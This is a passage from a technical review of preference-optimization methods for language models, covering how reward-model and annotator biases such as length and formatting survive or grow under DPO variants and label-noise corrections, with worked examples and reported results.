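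Some of the growth may come from turning scores into preference labels. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* compared methods that used the same reward model, which had been trained to counteract length bias. Policies trained on labels derived from the scores, using DPO or a variant called SimPO, still showed a length bias, while policies trained directly on the scores did not. The researchers suggest that the conversion may bring the bias back. For example, suppose the longer response scores 0.1 higher in 70 of 100 pairs and 0.3 lower in the other 30. Longer responses then score slightly lower on average, but 70% of the labels favor them. The methods also used different training losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

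### Would fresh responses help?

If the problem is that the policy drifts away from the data, an obvious fix is to collect judgments on its new responses. Tang and colleagues tested whether this helps when the online method has no better source of labels than the offline method. They relabeled four preference datasets with an 11-billion-parameter oracle, a model whose preferences they treated as the truth. They trained one policy offline on these labels. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels and used it to judge the policy's new responses.

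The online policies did better on all four datasets, both in their best results and for most values of KL divergence from the starting policy. Past a certain divergence, both kinds of training made the policy worse as measured by the oracle, even though it kept improving on its training objective.

Tang and colleagues then investigated why online training did better. They saved every response and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. This brought little improvement except on the Arena dataset, although the same data in its original order would reproduce the online run exactly. So the policy had to see the right responses at about the time it was likely to write them; having them somewhere in the data wasn't enough. Offline training improved when at least one response in each pair came from the policy at the start of training, but not when responses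 came from a much better policy. Larger models, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline training but didn't close it.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) attributes part of the gap between offline and iterative DPO to the separate preference model. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses in each of several rounds, and a preference model, fitted to the original data, labels them. Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63%, and iterative DPO reached 73% after three rounds. The preference model was better than DPO's implicit reward at picking out the best and worst of several new responses. A policy trained offline to match the preference model's probabilities as well as the original labels had a win rate of 68%, so about half of iterative DPO's advantage was available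 without any new responses.

In both studies the labels came from a model that the researchers treated as the truth, so neither study tested what happens when the labels are biased. Zhang and colleagues did test random errors. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than offline DPO, 54% against 49%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO's win rate fell to 38%, while iterative DPO's was 19% after the first round and 11% after the third. The preference model had become so unreliable that each round of its labels made the policy worse.

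Fresh responses give the policy more chances to exploit a judge that always prefers longer answers. But a judge that slightly prefers 60-word answers to 50-word ones but dislikes 200-word ones would stop the policy from writing ever longer answers. A fixed dataset of short answers can't do this.

*From Lists to Emojis* provides the most direct evidence. The researchers planted a bias in a reward model by adding to its training data a small number of pairs in which the response with bold text or a list always won. When two versions of an answer differed only in format, this reward model chose the one with bold text 83% of the time and the one with a list 80% of the time. The researchers then used it to label responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One policy trained on 60,000 prompts at once, using responses from the starting model. Another trained in three rounds of 20,000 prompts,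 generating new responses for each round, so both methods made the same number of requests to the reward model.

After its first round, the iterative policy used bold text and lists about as much as the policy trained on all 60,000 prompts at once, so tripling the data in a single round made little difference to the bias. After two more rounds with fresh responses, the iterative policy used this formatting considerably more, and so did a policy trained with online reinforcement learning.

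Other results support this. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that subtracting a length penalty from the reward shortened an iteratively trained model's answers by only about 1%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives sample answers from two models trained with DPO on an uncorrected reward model's labels. These answers were longer and had more bold text and paragraphs than the models' answers before DPO.

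The comparison in *From Lists to Emojis* probably understates how much offline methods can vary. Its offline policy learned from the starting model's own responses, which Tang and colleagues found to be the most useful kind. A public dataset contains other models' responses, with their own differences in style, and a policy trained on it could be either more or less biased than one trained on fresh responses.

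## Can the data show which features are biases?

Ferrara and colleagues prove, in a simple model of voting, that no analysis of the existing labels can reveal a bias that all annotators share. The labels fit equally well whether a feature is valuable or everyone is biased towards it, so developers need information from outside the dataset to tell which is true.

### Why a shared bias looks like quality

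In their model, δ(x, y) is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Annotator k judges by the reward r plus a personal bias θ_k for responses with the feature. Writing r₁ for r(x, y₁) and so on, the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ( r₁ − r₂ + θ_k (δ₁ − δ₂) ).

Now add c times the feature to the reward, and subtract c from every annotator's bias. The expression inside σ becomes

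r₁ − r₂ + c(δ₁ − δ₂) + (θ_k − c)(δ₁ − δ₂) = r₁ − r₂ + θ_k (δ₁ − δ₂),

which is what it was before. Every predicted vote stays the same, for any c and any number of labels.

Suppose three annotators repeatedly compare two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they have a bulleted list. They choose the list 62%, 73% and 82% of the time. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Reward for a list | Biases of the three annotators | Predicted votes for the list |
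|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 62%, 73%, 82% |
| 1 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 62%, 73%, 82% |
| 2 | −1.5, −1.0, −0.5 | 62%, 73%, 82% |

In the first row, lists are worthless and every annotator is biased towards them, while in the last row, lists are so valuable that every annotator undervalues them. The third annotator's bias exceeds the first's by 1 in every row, so the labels determine the differences between annotators but not their average bias.

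Ferrara and colleagues also prove that this is the only new ambiguity, beyond the constants that DPO ignores anyway. All the best fits predict the same votes, because the loss is strictly convex in the log-odds of each vote. So if two annotators judged the same pair, and only one response has the feature, any change in the reward gap must come with the same offsetting change in both biases. If a chain of such shared pairs links all the annotators, the change is the same for all of them. If the annotators form two groups with no such pair in common, each group has its own unknown constant, so nobody can compare biases across the groups.

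When both responses have the feature or both lack it, the bias cancels, so these pairs give unbiased information about other aspects of quality, but none about how the feature itself affects quality. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* about an AI judge that favours long responses. They argue that without unbiased human labels, no number of the judge's scores can determine how a change to a model affects users.

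The choice of c matters because each explanation leads to a different policy. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so moving c into the reward multiplies the odds of a response with the feature, relative to the same response without it, by e^(c/β). If c = β, the odds rise by a factor of 2.72, so a model that would use the feature 50% of the time if developers treated the preference as bias would use it about 73% of the time if they treated it as taste. With β = 0.1, this happens at c = 0.1, which corresponds to only a 52.5% vote between otherwise identical answers.

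Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any irrationality. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Someone who always picks the padded answer may like padding and choose well, or hate padding and reliably choose the opposite of what they want. They argue that the second explanation is about as simple as the first, so we can't rule it out as too contrived. They also argue that some absurd explanations, such as that the person has no preferences and just behaves that way, are simpler than any reasonable one. Watching the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help. They conclude that we need normative assumptions, which we can't get from observation.

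Ferrara and colleagues found a much smaller ambiguity, of one number per feature, because they assume that annotators are biased only towards features the developer has declared and otherwise vote according to quality.

### Outside information

**A declared target.** Developers can state how often the feature should appear. To move a policy from rate p to rate t, they need

c = β [ log(t/(1 − t)) − log(p/(1 − p)) ].

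At β = 0.1, a policy that signs 96.7% of its answers with a woman's name needs c = −0.34 to reach 50%. Choosing a target like 50% assumes that a right rate exists, which is plausible for names but not for length, since the right length depends on the question. Without a target, Ferrara and colleagues' method keeps roughly the reference policy's rate. That is also a choice, and it preserves any bias the reference policy already had.

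**Trusted judgments.** If some annotators are known to have no bias, θ_k = 0 for them. Their votes show the feature's true value, and comparing the other annotators with them gives each one's bias.

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels in a similar way. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. Humans also label a random 1,000 of these pairs. In this sample, the judge again picks the longer answer 70% of the time, but the humans pick it only 55% of the time. Subtracting the 15-point difference from the judge's 70% on the full set gives a corrected figure of 55%. This assumes that the human-labelled pairs are representative of the ones developers care about, and that the humans are right. If the humans are also biased towards longer answers, the correction leaves their bias in place.

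The correction is also only as precise as the 1,000 human labels allow, however many AI labels there are. Frankel and colleagues therefore apply only a fraction a of it during training. The fraction that minimises the expected squared error in each training step is approximately

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the AI labels' bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variance in the human labels' training signal that the AI labels don't explain. If B² = S/n, the method leaves half the bias in place. This may be a good trade for overall accuracy, but it suits developers less if their main concern is the bias.

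Researchers can intervene by changing one feature of a response and leaving the rest alone. If the edit changes nothing else, annotators' votes show whether they respond to the feature itself or to something that usually accompanies it. This is how Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators disliked jargon, even though responses with jargon won more often in the dataset.

But interventions don't resolve the ambiguity by themselves. The bulleted list example was already an ideal intervention, and all three explanations fit it. From votes on such pairs, developers can learn only the sum of the feature's reward and the annotator's bias. To separate the two, they have to add a judgment of their own, for example that both versions are equally good. Training on ties relies on the same judgment.

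Interventions are more useful when two features usually occur together. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained reward models on labels that depended on truthfulness and instruction-following. They varied the correlation between the two features from 0 to 0.9; in the full dataset they drew on, it is 0.63. As the correlation rose, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on test data similar to the training data, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on test data where the features were negatively correlated. They recommend that developers deliberately vary features when collecting preferences, because changes to the model's architecture can only partly make up for missing combinations.

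Suppose users of one website prefer long answers and users of another prefer short ones, but both prefer accurate answers. Invariant risk minimization, described in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), looks for features that support the same best predictor in every environment (here, each website). It would keep accuracy and drop length. The method assumes that the spurious correlations vary between environments while the relevant relationships stay the same.

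Either half of this assumption can fail. If users of both websites prefer long answers, length looks like quality. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rewards are more reliable in some contexts than in others. If only one website's users can check facts, accuracy will predict votes better there, and the method may treat accuracy as spurious.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to individual annotators. It proves that, under certain technical assumptions, the data can reveal which factors all annotators use. These are the legitimate factors only if every annotator uses all the legitimate ones and no spurious factor is shared by all of them. The second condition fails when all annotators share a bias, and shared biases cause the most trouble. The first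 is also demanding, since a single annotator who ignores factual accuracy would make accuracy count as spurious.

Ng and colleagues also consider the case where developers specify which feature is spurious. Their method then keeps only factors that are statistically independent of that feature. If complete answers tend to be longer, specifying length as spurious would make the method discard completeness too.

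### Causal DPO

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use a standard tool from causal inference to try to remove bias caused by confounders, background factors that influence both what annotators see and how they vote. In HH-RLHF, the confounder is the annotator's task. Some annotators asked for help and chose the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the safer one. In SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts and replies, the confounder is the subreddit, since each community has its own questions and tastes.

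Le and colleagues assume this causal graph, where U is the confounder, X the prompt, Y₁ and Y₂ the responses, and L the label:

U → X → (Y₁, Y₂) → L, and U → L.

For SHP they add an arrow from U to the responses, because members of the subreddit write those too. If U includes every confounder, the backdoor adjustment gives the vote we'd see if someone assigned the prompt and responses independently of U:

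P(L | do(x, y₁, y₂)) = Σ_u P(L | x, y₁, y₂, u) P(u).

Suppose y₁ beats y₂ 80% of the time in one subreddit and 20% in another, and 90% of the votes on such pairs come from the first. Ordinary DPO fits the overall rate, 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. The adjustment gives 50% if it weights the subreddits equally, as Le and colleagues do for small sets of confounders.

However, their training loss doesn't compute this adjustment. It inserts several values of U into the prompt in turn and averages the DPO loss over them:

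L = −(1/K) Σ_k log σ( β log(π(y_w|x, u_k) / π_ref(y_w|x, u_k)) − β log(π(y_l|x, u_k) / π_ref(y_l|x, u_k)) ).

The loss uses the same recorded label with every u_k, even when the vote came from a different subreddit. In the example, y₁ wins 74% of the time whichever subreddit the prompt names. A flexible policy that minimises the loss therefore predicts 74% for both subreddits, as DPO would. To get 50%, training would have to pair each vote with its own subreddit and average the predictions afterwards.

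The adjustment also needs votes on similar pairs under every value of U, but HH-RLHF's annotators judged responses to requests for help only on helpfulness and responses to attempts to provoke harm only on safety. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar created synthetic labels for the missing combinations to test how well reward models predict them. All three of their models scored just below 55% on these combinations when trained on the original arrangement, and accuracy rose as they added the combinations to the training data. Even with complete data, weighting helpfulness and safety equally would mean judging responses to a request for phone-hacking instructions half on helpfulness, which few developers would want.

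Le and colleagues compared their method with DPO on three small models. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen response.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, Causal DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Causal DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
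| SHP, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| SHP, TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.6% | 63.7% | 52.8% | 55.0% |
| SHP, Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 55.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.4% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, TinyLlama-1.1B | 58.2% | 60.2% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 60.2% | 62.9% | 58.2% | 57.5% |

Causal DPO did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but this is weak evidence that it removes confounding. The held-out labels have the same confounding as the training labels, so a correct adjustment could easily lower accuracy on them. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points, which is larger than any of the gains on HH-RLHF. The win rates also depend heavily on the judge. For the 3-billion-parameter model on SHP, the gain was half a point with one judge and 14 points with another.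 Seeing each pair with several subreddit names may also help for another reason, such as making the model less sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt.

Even a correct adjustment couldn't remove a bias that all groups share. If every subreddit favours long answers, the average across subreddits will also reflect that preference.

### Doubly robust preference optimization

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, that the models used in alignment may be wrong. Its method, DRPO, estimates how often annotators would prefer a response from the policy π to one from the reference policy, and trains π to increase this rate, with a KL penalty.

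There are two obvious ways to estimate it. One is to fit a preference model ĝ(x, y, y′), which predicts how often y beats y′, and apply it to the policy's responses. This fails if ĝ is wrong. The other is to reweight the recorded votes by w(y) = π(y|x) / π̂_ref(y|x), so that responses the new policy favours count for more. This fails if π̂_ref, the estimate of the policy that wrote the responses, is wrong. DRPO combines them. For each pair in the dataset, with Z = 1 if Y₁ won and 0 otherwise, it computes

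½ E_{y∼π}[ ĝ(x, y, Y₁) + ĝ(x, y, Y₂) ] + ½ [ w(Y₁) − w(Y₂) ] · [ Z − ĝ(x, Y₁, Y₂) ],

and averages the results. The first term is the preference model's prediction, and the second uses the model's errors on recorded votes to correct it.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one short and one padded, and annotators prefer the padded one 70% of the time. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the new policy gives the padded one 80% of the time. If identical answers count as half a win, the padded answer beats a random reference answer 60% of the time and the short one does so 40% of the time. The new policy's true win rate against the reference policy is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

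| Preference model | Estimated reference policy | Prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (70% for padded) | Right or wrong | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Wrong (50% for padded) | Right (50% padded) | 0.50 | +0.06 | 0.56 |
| Wrong (50% for padded) | Wrong (80% padded) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The correction averages zero if the preference model is right, whatever the weights are. If the reference policy is right, the weights are right too, and the correction makes up for the preference model's mistake. The estimate therefore stays wrong as the data grows only when both are wrong, a property called double robustness. When both are slightly off, the bias is at most proportional to the product of the two errors, so it is usually small. The proof requires that the new policy never makes a response vastly more likely than the reference policy did, because otherwise a few votes would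 get enormous weights. DRPO limits the weights in training, which keeps them stable but makes the correction approximate.

DRPO is only partly offline in the sense used so far. It needs no new human votes, but during training it generates two or three new responses per prompt for the preference model to judge.

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator on movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true source of preferences. They used random numbers as the wrong preference model and the language model before fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 3,000 pairs, the root mean squared error was 0.02 with both right, 0.13 with only the preference model wrong, 0.09 with only the reference policy wrong, and 0.21 with both wrong. These results mostly support the theory. But with the wrong preference model, the error hardly fell between 2,000 and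 3,000 pairs, although in theory it should shrink towards zero. This may be because the researchers capped the weights in this test too.

They then trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with a reference policy they considered misspecified. An AI judge preferred DRPO's summaries to those of seven DPO variants 57.5% to 98.5% of the time. The 98.5% was against IPO, which suggests IPO's default settings didn't suit the task. The judge's instructions also favoured shorter summaries, so length differences may have affected the results. On HH-RLHF, DRPO did about as well as DPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model, and better with a more flexible one.

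None of these experiments included a bias shared by the annotators, and double robustness does not protect against one. Xu and colleagues define the correct preference model as the one that matches the annotators' votes. If padding is worthless and the 70% is entirely bias, unbiased annotators would be indifferent and the answer in the example should be 0.50. DRPO still converges to 0.56 even when both models are correct, and the policy that scores highest, at 0.60, always gives the padded answer.

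DRPO can correct a biased preference model if the votes are trustworthy. Suppose the preference model favours the padded answer 70% of the time, but the recorded votes come from indifferent annotators. With the right reference policy, DRPO adds a correction of −0.06 to the prediction of 0.56, which gives an estimate of 0.50.

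## Do corrections for random label errors remove bias?

Several variants of DPO correct for wrong labels in the dataset. Most assume that the errors are random, and when they are, the corrections can undo much of the damage. If the errors favour a feature such as length, the same corrections often leave the bias in place, and some make it worse.

In the standard noise model, every label flips with the same probability ε, which is below ½. A response that would win a share p of votes without flips then wins

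q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With ε = 0.2, a 90% preference becomes 74%, and an even split stays even. Random flips at this rate weaken preferences without reversing them, so with enough data DPO still learns which response annotators prefer but underestimates how strongly they prefer it.

### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Write ℓ(w, l) for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and ℓ(l, w) for the loss with the two responses swapped. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, uses label smoothing, meaning that it treats each label as only probably right:

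(1 − ε) ℓ(w, l) + ε ℓ(l, w).

If one response wins every comparison, DPO pushes its reward gap towards infinity, while cDPO with ε = 0.2 stops at log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference. This prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the label flips. If flips have already lowered a response's win rate from 100% to 80%, cDPO lowers the preference further, to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

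Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it, and rescale the result:

[(1 − ε) ℓ(w, l) − ε ℓ(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose w is the response that annotators really prefer, and ε = 0.2. With probability 0.8 the label is right, and the loss is [0.8 ℓ(w, l) − 0.2 ℓ(l, w)] / 0.6. With probability 0.2 it has flipped, and the loss is [0.8 ℓ(l, w) − 0.2 ℓ(w, l)] / 0.6. The average is

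[(0.64 − 0.04) ℓ(w, l) + (0.16 − 0.16) ℓ(l, w)] / 0.6 = ℓ(w, l),

which is the DPO loss on the correct label. On average, then, robust DPO (rDPO) trains the policy as if no label had flipped.

For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues find that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many at 40%. The weight that DPO's gradient gives a pair fades as the policy learns it, but the subtraction makes rDPO's weight always larger by ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 at ε = 0.2. If each pair has a single label, rDPO's loss therefore falls without limit as the reward gap grows. The theory avoids this by assuming that the policy's parameters are bounded.

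Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true source of preferences. After they flipped 40% of the labels, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO. DPO with clean labels also averaged 0.99.

### Where the flip rate comes from

The theory assumes that ε is known, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tuning it by cross-validation. Its true value is known in one case, when software randomly flips answers to protect annotators' privacy. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) analyses this case. The software flips each answer with probability 1/(1 + e^s) before anyone sees it, where a smaller s gives more privacy. With s = 1.39, the flip rate is 20%.

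For ordinary datasets, developers might try to estimate the error rate ε from how often annotators disagree. Suppose every pair has one clearly better response and two annotators each make independent errors 20% of the time. They then agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of pairs, and the developers can calculate the 20% error rate from that figure. But if both annotators always choose the longer response, they agree on every pair, so the estimated error rate is zero.

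Weng and colleagues also consider a harsher kind of error, in which a share α of labels comes from an arbitrary unknown distribution, which could include annotators who always choose the longer answer. They bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. With n pairs, the part of the bound due to random flips shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the part due to arbitrary errors is proportional to α and doesn't shrink as n grows. The shift term in the analysis by Moya and colleagues doesn't shrink either.

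### Unbiased DPO

A newer method needs only a rough idea of the flip rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, worked out how flips distort the optimal policy and built the inverse of that distortion into the loss. Let m be the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let a = ε/(1 − ε). Their unbiased DPO loss (UDPO) is

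−log[ (e^m + a) / (e^m + 1) ].

Apart from a constant, this equals −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], where the expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label when labels flip at rate ε. Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this loss and set it aside because its average over the flips differs from the clean DPO loss. That difference matters little, because the important property is where the loss has its minimum. Weng and colleagues prove that fitting this likelihood gives a nearly optimal rate of learning under random flips.

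The losses differ most on pairs where the policy disagrees with the label. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up at ε = 0.2.

| Margin | Probability the policy gives the label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

DPO and rDPO give the most weight to the pairs whose labels most contradict the policy, while UDPO gives those pairs almost none, on the assumption that their labels have probably been flipped.

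Wang and colleagues trained two small models on HH-RLHF and on Reddit summaries, with 0%, 20% or 40% of labels flipped, and had GPT-5 compare their outputs with those of the same models before preference training. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average win rate was 71.4% with DPO, 70.7% with cDPO, 84.7% with rDPO and 85.9% with UDPO. Much of the improvement appeared even with no labels flipped. On the summaries, UDPO beat DPO by 14 points with the original labels and by 21 points with 40% flipped. Correcting errors already in the original labels may explain this, but the loss may also have helped for some other reason.

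### What happens to a shared preference

These corrections infer the error-free preferences from the votes, so we can calculate what they do when the votes are biased. Suppose annotators compare two equally good answers, one of them padded, and a flexible policy is trained on many of these votes. The table shows how strongly the policy would prefer the padded answer under each loss, assuming a flip rate of 20%.

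| Votes for the padded answer | DPO | cDPO | rDPO and UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 67% |
| 70% | 70% | 62% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 100% |

The last column is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), the noise model solved for p. If random flips had weakened an 83% preference to 70%, restoring it to 83% would be right. Here the correct preference is 50%, so rDPO and UDPO make the bias worse. cDPO reduces the bias, but it weakens preferences for accurate answers in the same way.

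Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate in UDPO is harmless, provided that annotators would always agree on the better response if they made no errors. Developers can then safely choose a high value, which is UDPO's main practical advantage. But a high value can also amplify bias. For example, a flip rate of 30% turns a 70% preference for padding into a 100% preference.

The result also extends to error rates that vary from pair to pair, so it covers some biased datasets. A single assumed rate is enough, as long as it is below 50% and at least as high as the rate on every pair. In the earlier biased dataset of 1,000 pairs, annotators mislabelled 40% of the pairs in which the shorter response was better, and none of the others. If each pair of the first kind had a 40% chance of a wrong label, UDPO with an assumed rate of 40% would recover the right preference on both kinds,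 because annotators would still be more likely to choose the better response.

A correction for random label errors fails where bias changes which response the majority chooses. In the voting model of Ferrara and colleagues, most annotators choose the worse response when it has a feature they are biased towards and that bias outweighs the difference in quality. This happens when the two responses are close in quality, and the correction then makes the wrong majority look more certain.

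### Estimating the reliability of each pair

Another approach tries to find the wrong labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight w between 0 and 1, the probability that the annotator reported the true preference. If the policy gives the recorded label a probability of σ(m), the model for that label becomes

w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m).

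The method applies ordinary DPO to a pair when its weight w is 1, ignores the pair when w = ½, and trains on the reversed label when w = 0. Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy strongly contradicts the pair's label.

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI labels, after flipping some of the labels at random. They used a reward model to compare each policy's answers with those of a DPO policy trained on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate.

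| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

The method probably didn't get this result by finding the flipped labels. It lowered the weights of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and it also lowered the weights of 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At least half of the pairs whose weights it lowered had correct labels. Having only one vote per pair also limits how well any such method can do. Luo and colleagues show that when flipped and correct labels are equally common, the best possible test gets 1/(1 + e^|d|) of its decisions wrong, even if the true reward gap d is known. That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3.

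### Dr.DPO

Dr.DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, needs no flip rate and no weight for each pair. It minimises

−β′ log( average of e^(−loss/β′) ),

where "loss" is the DPO loss on one pair and β′ is a setting with a default of 1. In the gradient, each pair's weight is proportional to e^(−loss/β′), so pairs that the policy fits badly count for less. Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising against worst-case scenarios, but worst-case training in the usual sense does the opposite and gives badly fitted pairs more weight.

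Suppose 90% of pairs have a loss of 0.2 and the other 10% have a loss of 1.5. With β′ = 1, Dr.DPO gives them weights proportional to 0.82 and 0.22, which reduces the second group's share of the total weight from 10% to about 3%. DPO's gradient with respect to the margin is larger for badly fitted pairs, so this group contributes 32% of the total gradient before reweighting and 11% after. The reduction helps if the second group is mislabelled. But if most labels in the dataset follow a bias, the badly fitted pairs may be the correct ones that contradict it, and Dr.DPO then down-weights the best evidence against the bias.

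With β′ = 1, e^(−loss) is the probability that the policy gives the recorded label. Dr.DPO therefore maximises the average probability of the labels, while DPO maximises the average log-probability. Random flips change the expected average from P to ε + (1 − 2ε)P, and the same policy maximises both. This is why the method can resist random flips without knowing how common they are.

The same property makes it turn a majority preference into an absolute one. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is padded, and 60% of annotators prefer the padded one. If the policy prefers it with probability s, the average probability it assigns to the annotators' labels is 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s. This is highest at s = 1, so the optimal policy always prefers the padded answer, whereas under DPO it would do so with probability 0.6.

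Dr.DPO handles random label flips well. Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 49.0% of the time, and Dr.DPO's answers 61.7% of the time. Even without added flips, Dr.DPO ranked 66.2% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 63.6% for DPO. The researchers take this as a sign that the original labels contain noise. But following the annotators' majority more closely would raise this accuracy even if the majority is biased.

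### Flips that depend on length

The most direct test of these methods on biased errors is in *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), which compares DPO and Dr.DPO with its own method, GAPO. GAPO reduces the influence of pairs whose margins are fragile. For each batch, it moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest and measures how much each pair's margin falls. It then restores the original parameters and trains on the batch, giving less weight to the pairs whose margins fell most.

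This signal is only weakly related to label errors. After one pass through data with 20% of labels flipped at random, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest fifth by weight had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% in the highest fifth.

Cho and colleagues trained the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF with two kinds of label flips. Some were random, while others depended on response length and made the labels favour shorter responses. The table shows the share of test pairs in which the policy's reward was higher for the chosen response.

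| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr.DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

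With random flips, Dr.DPO was better than DPO at every rate. With length-dependent flips, it was 10 points better at a rate of 10%, but 5 points worse at 20% and 7 points worse at 40%, where it did worse than guessing. At 10%, the policy probably still learns mostly from correct labels, so the flipped pairs fit badly and Dr.DPO gives them less weight. With more flips, the policy probably learns to prefer shorter responses, so Dr.DPO gives less weight to correctly labeled pairs in which the longer response won.

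The size of Dr.DPO's advantage at 10% is uncertain. DPO's accuracy was lower with 10% length-dependent flips than with 20% or 30%, which suggests that single runs can vary by a few points.

GAPO held up better than Dr.DPO, but at 40% length-dependent flips it was level with DPO and barely above chance, whereas it reached 59.8% under random flips. Its advantage at lower flip rates may not come from the reweighting alone. GAPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, while DPO adds them up, so the two methods would treat length differently even without reweighting. SimPO also averages over tokens but doesn't reweight pairs in this way, so it would have been a useful comparison. Cho and colleagues did not include it in this test.

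### Flips that depend on another feature

In simulations with a linear reward, Luo and colleagues measured bias as the angle between the learned and true feature weights. When labels were flipped at random and features were normally distributed, the corrections barely changed this angle, because such flips shrink the weights without changing their direction. The better corrections restored the weights' size. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the relative error in the weights was 0.63 for DPO, 0.41 for rDPO and 0.38 for reliability weighting.

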